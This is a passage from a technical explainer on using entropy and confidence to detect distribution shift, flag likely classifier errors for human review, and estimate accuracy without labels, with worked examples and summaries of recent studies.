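When the classes move in the same direction, entropy falls steadily as the error rises. When they move towards each other, more inputs lie near the boundary, and both entropy and error rise. A rise or fall in entropy therefore doesn't indicate whether the classifier has become better or worse.

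The classifier also makes these errors with high confidence. At x = 2 in the shifted domain, it gives the positive class a probability of 0.982, with an entropy of 0.09 nats, but 88% of the inputs there are negative. Yi and colleagues prove that when inputs have many dimensions, a shift can create regions where the source classifier is almost always wrong.

A two-sided test would still detect the move to 2 and 4 from a small batch, since the drop of 0.27 nats is larger than the source standard deviation of 0.23. A one-sided test for rising entropy would miss it. With more than one input dimension, only movement along the line joining the class centres affects this classifier. If both classes move at right angles to that line, neither test will detect the shift, because the distribution of entropies stays the same however far they move. The error also stays the same, so ignoring this shift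 is an advantage over a test on the raw inputs, which would detect it.

### Supply-chain classifiers during COVID-19

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, observed falling entropy in real data. The study used eight classification tasks from a supply-chain dataset, such as predicting a sales order's payment terms. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, used records from February to July 2020 for validation, and tested the models on later records.

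Lee measured failure by conformal coverage, the share of inputs for which a predicted set of classes contains the correct one. Conformal prediction produces this set in place of a single predicted class. One version adds classes to the set from the most probable downwards, up to a limit on their total probability. Developers set the limit on labelled data so that the set contains the correct class for a chosen share of inputs, here 90%. The 90% guarantee requires new data to resemble the labelled data, so a shift can break it.

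All eight tasks had the same change of period, but their average coverage losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. The table shows the seven tasks for which Lee also reported the change in mean entropy between the validation and test periods.

| Task | Loss of coverage (points) | Change in entropy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 77.1 | −1.979 | +0.629 |
| Shipping conditions | 71.6 | −0.746 | +0.408 |
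| Sales group | 71.2 | −1.274 | +0.176 |
| Shipping point | 18.5 | +0.469 | +0.073 |
| Plant | 10.6 | +0.181 | +0.131 |
| Delivery terms | 8.5 | +0.364 | +0.350 |
| Sales office | 0.1 | +0.032 | +0.104 |

Entropy fell in the three tasks that lost more than 70 points and rose in the four milder ones. An operator who treated rising entropy as a warning would have worried about the shipping point and been reassured about payment terms, where coverage had dropped from 91% to 14%.

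Lee attributes the confident errors to models that relied heavily on one feature whose values had changed. For shipping conditions and sales group, the most important feature was the sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the test period had occurred in training. A decision tree compares a number with fixed cut-offs. If document numbers increase over time, all the new ones fall beyond the last cut-off. The tree then treats them like the latest documents from training, which does not make its output less certain.

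Three standard tests for a change in the inputs, including a domain classifier, detected a shift on all eight tasks, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (rank correlations of at most 0.19). The top feature's share of total feature importance was more closely related to the loss, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks, and developers can compute it before using the model. But this measure worked much less well for random forests and neural networks.

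The entropy result comes from seven tasks in one dataset and one type of model, and outcomes varied a great deal between training runs. Whether entropy falls or rises doesn't reliably show how serious the problem is. In the example with two bell curves, entropy also rose when the classes moved towards each other, and the error nearly doubled.

### Testing for harm instead of shift

Because many shifts are harmless, recent work has tried to raise an alarm only when accuracy has fallen. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the model performs excessively worse than it did on the source, and aims to detect such shifts quickly while limiting false alarms. Without target labels, errors cannot be observed, so any such method needs a substitute for them, and entropy is one candidate.

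Amoukou and colleagues use a second model that predicts the first model's errors:

1. Train the second model on labelled data to estimate the size of the first model's error on each input.
2. On further labelled source data, find a threshold such that most inputs with a higher estimate really do have large errors.
3. In use, track the share of inputs above this threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when that share exceeds the source rate of large errors by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for sampling error at every point in time.

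The second model only has to rank inputs roughly correctly, not estimate their errors accurately. In experiments on four tabular datasets, its estimates explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Even so, thresholds chosen on the source could keep false discoveries below 20% of the flagged inputs, and this share almost always stayed below 25% after the shift. The experiments favoured the method somewhat, because Amoukou and colleagues created the shifts by removing most of a subgroup from the training data and then gradually bringing it back, and errors concentrated in a recognisable subgroup are relatively easy to predict.

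They note that a calibrated two-class model's own probability could replace the second model, with values near 0.5 counting as uncertain. This amounts to tracking the share of high-entropy inputs. In the bell-curve example, the share of inputs with entropy above 0.5 nats falls from 33% to 5% when the classes move to 2 and 4, so the monitor would raise no alarm even though the error triples. The method's guarantee assumes that inputs with small errors do not exceed the threshold more often than in the source. That assumption holds in this example, but the guarantee only limits false alarms and does not ensure that the monitor detects a harmful shift.

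Ordinary tests take as their null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so they tend to find no change when the batch is small. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test, also called the suitability filter, whose null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. The filter declares the classifier suitable only if it rejects that hypothesis. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

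The filter estimates accuracy using a logistic regression fitted on labelled source data. The regression uses entropy, confidence, energy and similar scores to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct. The filter then compares the average probability on a source test set with the average on the target data. Suppose these averages are 85% and 83%, and the acceptable drop is five points. If the standard error of the difference is one point, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the drop is 3.6 points, so the filter marks the classifier as suitable. If the standard error is two points, the limit is 5.3 points and the result is inconclusive.

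On satellite images of land use from different times and places, the filter detected every accuracy loss of more than three points. This result depends on the regression staying calibrated on the target, which Pouget and colleagues say nobody can guarantee without assumptions about the shift. They recommend ongoing quality checks and a stricter margin. In the bell-curve example, a regression based on entropy would estimate that accuracy had improved. The filter would therefore approve a classifier that is wrong almost half the time, and a larger batch would make this error more certain.

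A third approach measures disagreement between models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which gives the classifier's last layer a distribution over possible logits. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate of disagreement between any set and the classifier. It raises an alarm if this rate is higher than in, say, 90% of source batches. The operator doesn't need the training data at this stage.

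The table below shows how often several methods flagged batches of 50 inputs from three targets where the classifier was known to do worse. The false-alarm rate was 10%. Detectron is an older method that trains new models to disagree with the classifier on the target.

| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
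| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. On it, the output test that had done best in *Failing Loudly* had a detection rate barely above its false-alarm rate, while the methods based on several models did much better. On the hospital records, however, D3M averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

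Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days among hospital patients, then applied it to data from later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the target data, its performance fell, and all the methods detected it.

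D3M is closely related to entropy because it draws each alternative label at random from the class probabilities. The drawn label differs from the classifier's prediction about 40% of the time for an input with a confidence of 0.6, but only about 1% of the time at a confidence of 0.99. If a shift makes the classifier confidently wrong, this disagreement may fall, just as entropy does. The proof that D3M detects harmful shifts relies on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, and earlier sections described concept shifts that no label-free method can detect.

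### Judging a single input

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using a classifier's uncertainty to decide whether a single input is out of distribution. Entropy and similar scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its known classes to choose, so they can be high for a source input that is hard to classify and low for an input from elsewhere.

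Classifiers are uncertain about ambiguous images even when the images come from the source domain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a computer on it, but have only one official label. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

For the opposite case, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from that on real trucks. The network had learned only what separates trucks from cars, and many dogs fell on the truck side. Larger networks had a similar problem with pictures of striped textures, for which every uncertainty score they tried did about as well as guessing.

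To measure how common such failures are, they tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three sets of outside images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images, then measured the share of outside images it also accepted. This share is called the false positive rate at 95%, where "positive" means "from the source". The average rate was over 60% for each of the four scores: confidence, maximum logit, entropy and energy. Larger models did better but still accepted many outside images. With confidence as the score, the rate on images of unseen classes was 83% for ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% for the largest model, which had been pretrained on a huge collection of internet images.

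One proposed remedy is to use only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which an ensemble estimates by mutual information. Li and colleagues reply that epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and that it shrinks as source data accumulate. With unlimited source data it would vanish, even though out-of-distribution images would still exist. They demonstrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on a three-class problem, where adding training data made out-of-distribution detection worse until it was close to that of a single ordinary model.

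This argument is strongest when the source data completely determine the model, as they eventually do for a single linear layer. Large networks can fit the same source data and still disagree on other inputs, so an ensemble of them may keep some of its ability to detect inputs from outside the source domain. But in the coloured-digit experiments of Wimmer and colleagues, this disagreement depended on the shortcuts in the training data, so it is not a general measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

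Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about outside images. It improved detection of unseen classes on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten points. Li and colleagues see a conflict between detecting unseen classes and classifying shifted images accurately. Developers want a classifier to give the same answer for the same object regardless of camera or background, and the better they succeed, the harder it is to detect a change of camera from the classifier's output.

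This insensitivity can be a good thing for an operator who mainly wants to avoid errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 850 of 1,000 images from a new scanner. An ideal OOD detector would flag all 1,000, while an ideal error detector would flag only the 150 mistakes. If an entropy threshold accepts 600 images, all correctly labelled, its false positive rate as an OOD detector is 60%, but it has caught every error. Li and colleagues' results for unseen classes are more worrying for this operator, because the classifier is always wrong on those images.

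The distinction matters in one case from their language experiment. They gave sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Using any of the uncertainty scores, they accepted at least 95% of the pairs, so none of the scores beat chance at OOD detection. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so the model can still classify the pairs correctly. The false positive rate alone doesn't show how many of the accepted predictions were wrong.

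## Using entropy to flag predictions that are likely wrong

Classifiers sometimes label unfamiliar inputs correctly, so an operator cannot identify mistakes just by finding unfamiliar inputs. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when an uncertainty score, such as entropy, is below a threshold, and refers the remaining inputs to a person.

### Setting the threshold

The operator sets the threshold on labelled source data:

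1. Run the classifier on source inputs that it was not trained on. Record the entropy of each prediction and whether the prediction was right.
2. Sort the predictions from lowest to highest entropy.
3. For each possible threshold, compute the coverage, which is the share of inputs the classifier would answer, and the selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.
4. Choose a threshold with an acceptable combination of the two, for example the highest coverage with a risk below 2%.
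5. On new inputs, answer if the entropy is below the threshold and refer the input if it is not.

The next table does this for 1,000 invented cell images, 75 of them misclassified.

| Images answered, lowest entropy first | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 10 | 60% | 1.7% |
| 800 | 25 | 80% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 100% | 7.5% |

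A laboratory that accepts a risk of 2% would let the classifier label about 60% of images and send the rest to a haematologist. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) summarises it in one number. The AURC here is roughly the average of the last column, 2.8%. It would be about 7.5% if entropy were unrelated to errors, because the error rate would then be about the same at every coverage.

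The measured risk is only an estimate. Suppose the laboratory fixes a threshold and then checks it on fresh labelled source images, 250 of which fall below it. To be 95% confident that the true risk is under 5%, it can allow at most six errors among the 250, or 2.4%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared scores by this kind of guarantee, using one network trained on CIFAR-10. With 250 labelled images, scores based on distance between image features could not certify a risk of 5%. Confidence and entropy performed too similarly for a single trained network to show which was better. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* makes no claim about distribution shift, and such guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the labelled ones.

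Entropy can misrank predictions when a two-class classifier uses a cut-off other than 0.5. In screening, developers often set the cut-off well below 0.5 to miss fewer cases. With a cut-off of 0.2, a patient with a 0.21 probability of being sick and a patient with a 0.5 probability are both classified as sick. If these probabilities are correct, the first prediction has a 79% chance of being wrong and the second has a 50% chance. But their entropies are 0.51 and 0.69 nats, so entropy ranks the second prediction as more uncertain. Bernhardt and colleagues left an entropy score out of their two-class tasks because their cut-offs differed from 0.5. They used the probability of the reported class instead, which correctly ranks the first prediction as less certain.

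### The same threshold in a new domain

As an invented example, suppose a threshold refers 60% of errors and 10% of correct predictions in both the source and the target, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs.

| Per 1,000 inputs | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, referred | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong, answered | 20 | 120 |
| Right, referred | 95 | 70 |
| Right, answered | 855 | 630 |
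| Error among answered | 2.3% | 16% |

The threshold separates right from wrong predictions equally well in both domains. If this holds at every threshold, the AUROC is also the same. But a doctor told to expect one wrong answer in 44 will get about one in six.

The reason is that a threshold reduces the odds of an error by a fixed factor, and the result depends on the odds it starts from. If the threshold catches a share d of errors and refers a share f of correct predictions, then

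odds of an error among answered inputs = odds of an error among all inputs × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

Here the factor is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, which lowers the source odds from 50:950 to 20:855 and the target odds from 300:700 to 120:630. Lowering the target risk to 2.3% would require a factor of 0.055. To reach that factor, a stricter threshold that referred 60% of the correct predictions would need to catch 98% of the errors.

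Referrals also double, from 125 to 250 per 1,000. The haematologist may notice the increase but may not have time for the extra cases. Referring a fixed 12.5% of inputs, whatever their entropy, would keep the workload constant but let more errors through on the target than the original threshold does.

A shift can change how many errors an entropy threshold catches. The following table shows an extreme case, using a threshold of 0.5 nats and the two bell curves from the previous section, whose centres move from −1 and 1 to 2 and 4.

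| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Error among all inputs | 15.9% | 48.9% |
| AUROC of entropy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Inputs referred | 33% | 5% |
| Errors referred | 72% | 7% |
| Error among answered | 6.8% | 47% |

Entropy ranks errors better on the target than on the source, but the source threshold is almost useless there because nearly every prediction now has entropy below it. Errors still have higher entropy than most correct predictions, though both values are very low. A threshold of 0.003 nats would reduce the risk to 4.4% while answering 26% of inputs, but the operator can't identify that threshold from the unlabelled data. The source threshold can therefore be a bad choice even when a high AUROC on labelled target data shows that a good threshold exists.

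### Early benchmarks and the softmax baseline

By 2022, researchers had proposed many scores meant to detect errors better than plain softmax confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, argued that the field could not tell whether these scores worked. Researchers studying misclassification detection, selective prediction, OOD detection and the quality of uncertainty estimates all wanted to know when not to trust a classifier, but each group ran its tests by its own rules. Most tests also covered only a few of the reasons a classifier fails.

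Jaeger and colleagues compared the scores across a wider range of causes, including distorted images, new subtypes of known classes, changes of domain and entirely new classes. Plain confidence was the best method overall, though not in every comparison, and no alternative was consistently better.

Bernhardt and colleagues reached a similar result for medical images in the same year. They compared nine scores on six datasets, including tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and retinal photographs. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of three networks, a last-layer Laplace approximation and several methods that use the network's internal features. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every model with dropout, even when the score did not need it, and repeated the training five times.

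They avoided the AURC because it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its errors. For example, the ensembles raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, which lowers the risk–coverage curve even if the ranking is no better. They instead measured the AUROC and the share of errors missed when the threshold is set to refer 20% of correct predictions. On these measures, no score consistently beat plain confidence, and two other network designs gave the same result. A laboratory choosing a whole system would still benefit from the ensemble's extra accuracy, because the number of remaining errors also matters.

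Plain confidence detected errors with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most datasets it still missed a very high share of them. One feature-based method, TrustScore, compares an image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of another class. It worked well on some datasets but much worse than confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. The study focused on errors within the source domain, and only the tissue slides had training and test images from different clinical centres.

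### What perturbing the input adds

Later work has looked for information that the classifier's output does not contain. Kalita and Singh measured how predictions respond to six mild changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation, a little noise or slight blurring. They combined label stability, the share of changes that left the predicted class the same, with the average change in confidence to get a consistency score.

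The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on unshifted data, averaged over four convolutional networks and three runs each. The networks kept their ImageNet features, and only the last layer was trained on the new task.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | Landscapes and streets | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 |
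| Top-two logit margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 |
| Label stability | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 |

Entropy was slightly worse than confidence on three datasets and slightly better on the retinal scans. The consistency score was worse than both everywhere.

Consistency adds so little because a prediction can flip only if its margin, the top logit's lead over the runner-up, is at most √2 times the movement of the logits. Suppose the margin is 3. To make the runner-up the predicted class, a perturbation must lower the top logit by a and raise the runner-up's by b, with a + b at least 3. The total movement of the logits, √(a² + b²), is smallest when a and b are equal, at 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

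The margin is already known from the unperturbed image, so checking for flips adds information about errors only if wrong predictions tend to move further than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and compared the movements within each group. The size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing.

Confident errors were hard to detect with any of the scores. Each run had about 600 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, of which about 15 were wrong. The AUROC on this group was 0.773 for the margin, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.508 for label stability. Averaging the class probabilities over slightly shifted and mirrored copies of the image worked better than counting flips. On 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939.

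### Error detection under shift

Kalita and Singh then ran the same 14 networks on CIFAR-10 images with 19 types of distortion at five severities. The AUROC of confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.835. Entropy reached 0.837 and the consistency score 0.828, so the choice of score mattered much less than the shift did.

Noisy images were an exception to the averages, with the consistency score beating the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise raised the networks' confidence to 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blurring was the most useful perturbation, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. It removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On noisy images, right and wrong predictions with the same margin do respond differently to perturbation.

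This is hard to use without knowing what kind of shift to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and measured how much better it detected errors on noisy images than confidence features alone.

| Labelled data used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | +0.13 |
| Other distortions, including other types of noise | +0.067 |
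| Other distortions, with no noise | +0.002 |
| Undistorted images only | +0.009 |

The gain was large only when the training data contained labelled noisy images. Adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046 when blur was the unseen distortion.

Adversarial changes also raise confidence, but deliberately. When each pixel changed by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, confidence separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence. The consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.83. This fell to 0.09 when the attacker also tried to keep the prediction stable and could change each pixel by up to 4/255. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored stability.

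Kalita and Singh cite a large medical-imaging benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026), which tested error detection under realistic shifts and found that no single score was best across settings. As in the older benchmarks, elaborate scores were not consistently better, but here plain confidence was not always the best choice either.

A network's features may contain information that is missing from its output probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier computes its logit gap by subtracting one feature from another. An image with features 5 and 2 has a gap of 3, a confidence of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.19 nats. If no training image had a feature above 10, an image with features 50 and 47 is clearly unusual, but it has the same gap and therefore the same confidence and entropy.

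Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call this a structural blind spot of confidence, and entropy has the same blind spot in this example. Their score, CANARY, measures how typical an image's features are for its predicted class, using variation that confidence does not reflect. They chose all its settings on source data and tested it on 385 combinations of model and shift, with five pretrained networks. CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of them, measured by AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. The gains were largest on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A, and where confidence ranked source errors poorly.

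The count of 382 includes ties, so it mainly shows that the method rarely does harm. Earlier feature-based scores did worse. TrustScore failed on two of Bernhardt's datasets, and the distance scores in *ShiftGuard* underperformed even without a shift. A laboratory could test a feature-based score alongside confidence on its own source data. Shin and Kim found that the quality of the baseline on such data predicts the gain.

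### A vision-language model on multiple-choice questions

Choosing among lettered options is also a form of classification, so researchers can run the same test on models that generate text. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues did this in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026). They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, the 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes in RealWorldQA, and measured how well its confidence in an answer predicted whether the answer was right.

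The AUROC was 0.684 (95% confidence interval 0.645 to 0.720) on the original images and fell to 0.588 (0.549 to 0.628) with strong random noise added. Guessing would give between 0.460 and 0.541 on a test of this size, so some signal remained. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 50.8%.

These values give a rough estimate of how much selective prediction would help, assuming that confidence on right and on wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. If the model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, its error would fall from 34.4% to 22.5% on the original images, but only from 49.2% to 43.0% on the noisy ones.

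Piórczyński and colleagues also looked at the 168 questions that the model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the noisy one. The wrong answer led the correct option by an average margin of 0.258. Because these questions were selected for being answered wrongly, a wrong option had to be in the lead, and only the size of the lead is informative. One would need the corresponding lead on questions that the model still answered correctly to judge whether 0.258 is large. The AUROC is better evidence because it compares all right answers with all wrong ones.

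The test covers one model with about 3 billion parameters, one set of questions and one type of noise, and uses confidence instead of entropy. It shows that a language model's confidence can lose most of its value for finding errors when the data shifts, but not how common this is in larger or newer models.

### Errors with low entropy

Entropy fails to flag an error when the classifier has strong but misleading evidence for the wrong class. Spurious features, the shortcuts described earlier, can provide such evidence. Suppose that half of a hospital's chest X-rays carry a marker from a ward for severe pneumonia, and 95% of the patients with a marker are sick. The classifier has learned to label every marked X-ray as sick, with a confidence of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.20 nats. On the other X-rays it relies on the lungs, with a confidence of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.56 nats, and is right 75%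 of the time.

A second hospital puts the same marker on half of its X-rays for an unrelated reason, and only 30% of the marked patients are sick.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| With marker, right | 475 | 150 |
| With marker, wrong | 25 | 350 |
| No marker, right | 375 | 375 |
| No marker, wrong | 125 | 125 |
| AUROC of entropy | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Error among answered, threshold 0.4 nats | 5% | 70% |

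The entropies are the same in both hospitals, so the number of referrals doesn't change. At the target hospital, the system keeps its predictions for the 500 patients it mostly gets wrong and refers the 500 it mostly gets right. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the marked X-rays have the lowest entropy.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that most influence a prediction, to examine confident failures of chest X-ray classifiers across hospitals. In this example, Grad-CAM might highlight the marker instead of the lungs. An operator can make these maps for confident predictions without labels, but someone with medical knowledge has to recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant.

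Changes in class frequencies can produce confident errors even when no feature is misleading. Kalita and Singh used retinal scans from four classes, one of which is drusen, small deposits under the retina. Drusen made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen test scans, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable under perturbation as any others.

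They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but on average 82% of its predictions for them survived a perturbation. A person who trusted stable predictions would have accepted many of these errors, although stability is not the same as low entropy. Correcting the probabilities for the true class frequencies raised average drusen recognition across the retinal models from 14% to 53%. An operator without labels would have to estimate those frequencies and assume label shift.

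Changing the threshold cannot correct the classifier's errors on inputs from unseen classes. The earlier threshold catches 60% of errors and refers 10% of correct predictions on known cell types. If 100 of 1,000 cells in the target belong to a sixth type and the error rate on the other 900 is still 5%, the system answers 18 of those 900 wrongly and about 770 correctly. If the new cells resemble a known type so closely that the threshold refers only 40 of them, the system also answers the other 60, all wrongly. The error rate among answered cells is then 9.2% instead of 2.3%, and more than three quarters of the errors are cells of the new type.

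How often such inputs go undetected depends on what they look like. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.890. The AUROC was 0.853 for the photographs in CIFAR-100, which are more similar to those in CIFAR-10. A separate OOD detector may catch some of the inputs that confidence misses, but a distance-based one did no better in this test, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.801.

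Entropy also fails to flag errors that all members of an ensemble share, as in the earlier example of the stain's tint. If five networks were each wrong on 10% of images and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only one image in 100,000. But if all five relied on the ward marker, their averaged prediction on the marked X-rays would still have a confidence of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.20 nats.

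Kalita and Singh trained ensembles of five last layers on top of the same network, which raised the AUROC only from 0.851 for a single last layer to 0.854. Bernhardt and colleagues trained whole networks separately, but on the same images, and found no consistent gain in error detection. Adding a network trained at a hospital that uses markers differently could expose errors that five networks from the first hospital share, because the new network would be less likely to repeat them.

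## Estimating accuracy and ranking models without labels

An operator may be able to estimate how many predictions are wrong without being able to find them all. The estimate can be correct even if some correct predictions look uncertain and some wrong ones look certain, as long as there are equally many of each. Each estimation method relies on its own assumption about how the target data differ from the source data.

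### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is average confidence, the mean of the classifier's top probabilities over the target inputs. It assumes that overconfident and underconfident predictions balance out on the target.

The difference of confidences corrects this figure using source data. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, give the formula as

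estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and 94% mean confidence on the source, and 85% mean confidence on the target. The average confidence method estimates target accuracy at 85%, and the difference of confidences method estimates it at 81%. The second method assumes that the classifier is as overconfident on the target as on the source, here by four points. If the shift raises overconfidence to 12 points, the true accuracy is 73% and the second estimate is eight points too high.

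### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts uncertain predictions instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled source inputs that it was not trained on.
2. Give each of these inputs a score that is high when the classifier is certain. The score can be confidence or negative entropy, −H.
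3. Find the threshold that leaves a share of source inputs below it equal to the source error rate.
4. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold.

For example, suppose the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 source images, so 10% of them must score below the threshold. If exactly 100 of them have an entropy above 0.60 nats, the threshold for negative entropy is −0.60. On the target, 230 of 1,000 images have an entropy above 0.60 nats and so score below the threshold, which gives an estimated error of 23%.

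Someone with the target labels could check this estimate by dividing the images into four groups.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold (high entropy) | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Above the threshold (low entropy) | 80 | 690 | 770 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

ATC counts everything in the first row as an error, while the true errors are in the first column. The 150 wrong predictions below the threshold belong to both, so they cancel:

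estimated error − true error = (right below − wrong above) / total

With 80 images in each of these groups, the estimate is exact. But if the laboratory used the same threshold to decide which images to send to a haematologist, it would miss the 80 wrong predictions above the threshold. If the shift made another 100 of the confident predictions wrong, the true error would be 33%, but the estimate would still be 23%.

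The operator chooses the threshold for average thresholded confidence (ATC) so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error rate. ATC assumes that this equality also holds on the target. The confidences don't need to be calibrated, since squeezing them all into the range from 0.9 to 1 would move the threshold with them and leave the estimate unchanged. With two classes, entropy and confidence give the same ATC estimate, and temperature scaling doesn't change it.

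Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works for a simple kind of shortcut. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main feature is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2 for positive examples and between −2.2 and −0.2 for negative ones. A second feature, the shortcut, is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 90% of source examples. The classifier adds the two features and predicts positive if the sum is above zero, with more confidence the further the sum is from zero.

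For a positive example whose shortcut matches, the sum lies between 1.2 and 3.2, so the classifier is always right. If the shortcut does not match, the sum lies between −0.8 and 1.2, and the classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The source error is therefore 4%. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 0.4 from zero, and 40% of the mismatched examples and none of the others fall within that distance. If the shortcut matches only half of the target examples, the true error and the estimate both rise to 20%.

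The estimate fails if the main feature also changes. Suppose the feature now reaches only 1.2 instead of 2.2. The classifier is then wrong on 80% of the mismatched examples, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. The estimated error is 30% and the true error is 40%.

ATC tracks the shortcut in this model because the model's confidence falls when the two features conflict. The classifier in the earlier ward-marker example ignored the lungs whenever it saw a marker, so a conflict did not affect its confidence, and its entropies were identical in the two hospitals. ATC, average confidence and the difference of confidences would all have estimated its error in the second hospital at 15%, but the true error was 47.5%.

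### Estimates from disagreement

Another method trains two networks on the same data from different random starting weights and estimates their error rate as the share of target inputs on which they disagree. With two classes, the networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 30% of inputs and both are wrong on 15%, they disagree on 15% + 15% = 30%, which is each network's true error rate. If both are wrong on 25%, they disagree on only 10%. The method therefore assumes that when one network is wrong, the other is also wrong half of the time. With more classes the condition is more complicated, because two wrong networks can also disagree.

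The bound by Rosenfeld and Garg, described earlier, replaces the second network with a critic and gives an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. It assumes that from source to target, the classifier's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, the allowance for sampling error with n source and m target inputs is

√((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

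With 1,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 8.7 points, which would raise the 40% bound in the earlier example to nearly 49%. With 10,000 inputs from each, the allowance is 2.7 points. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

### Estimates from class frequencies

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, use a different clue. If a classifier labels 80% of target inputs as sick but only half of them are, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, however confident it is. The operator does not know the true class frequencies in the target, so their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assumes that they are close to those in the source:

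1. Collect the classifier's probabilities for every target input.
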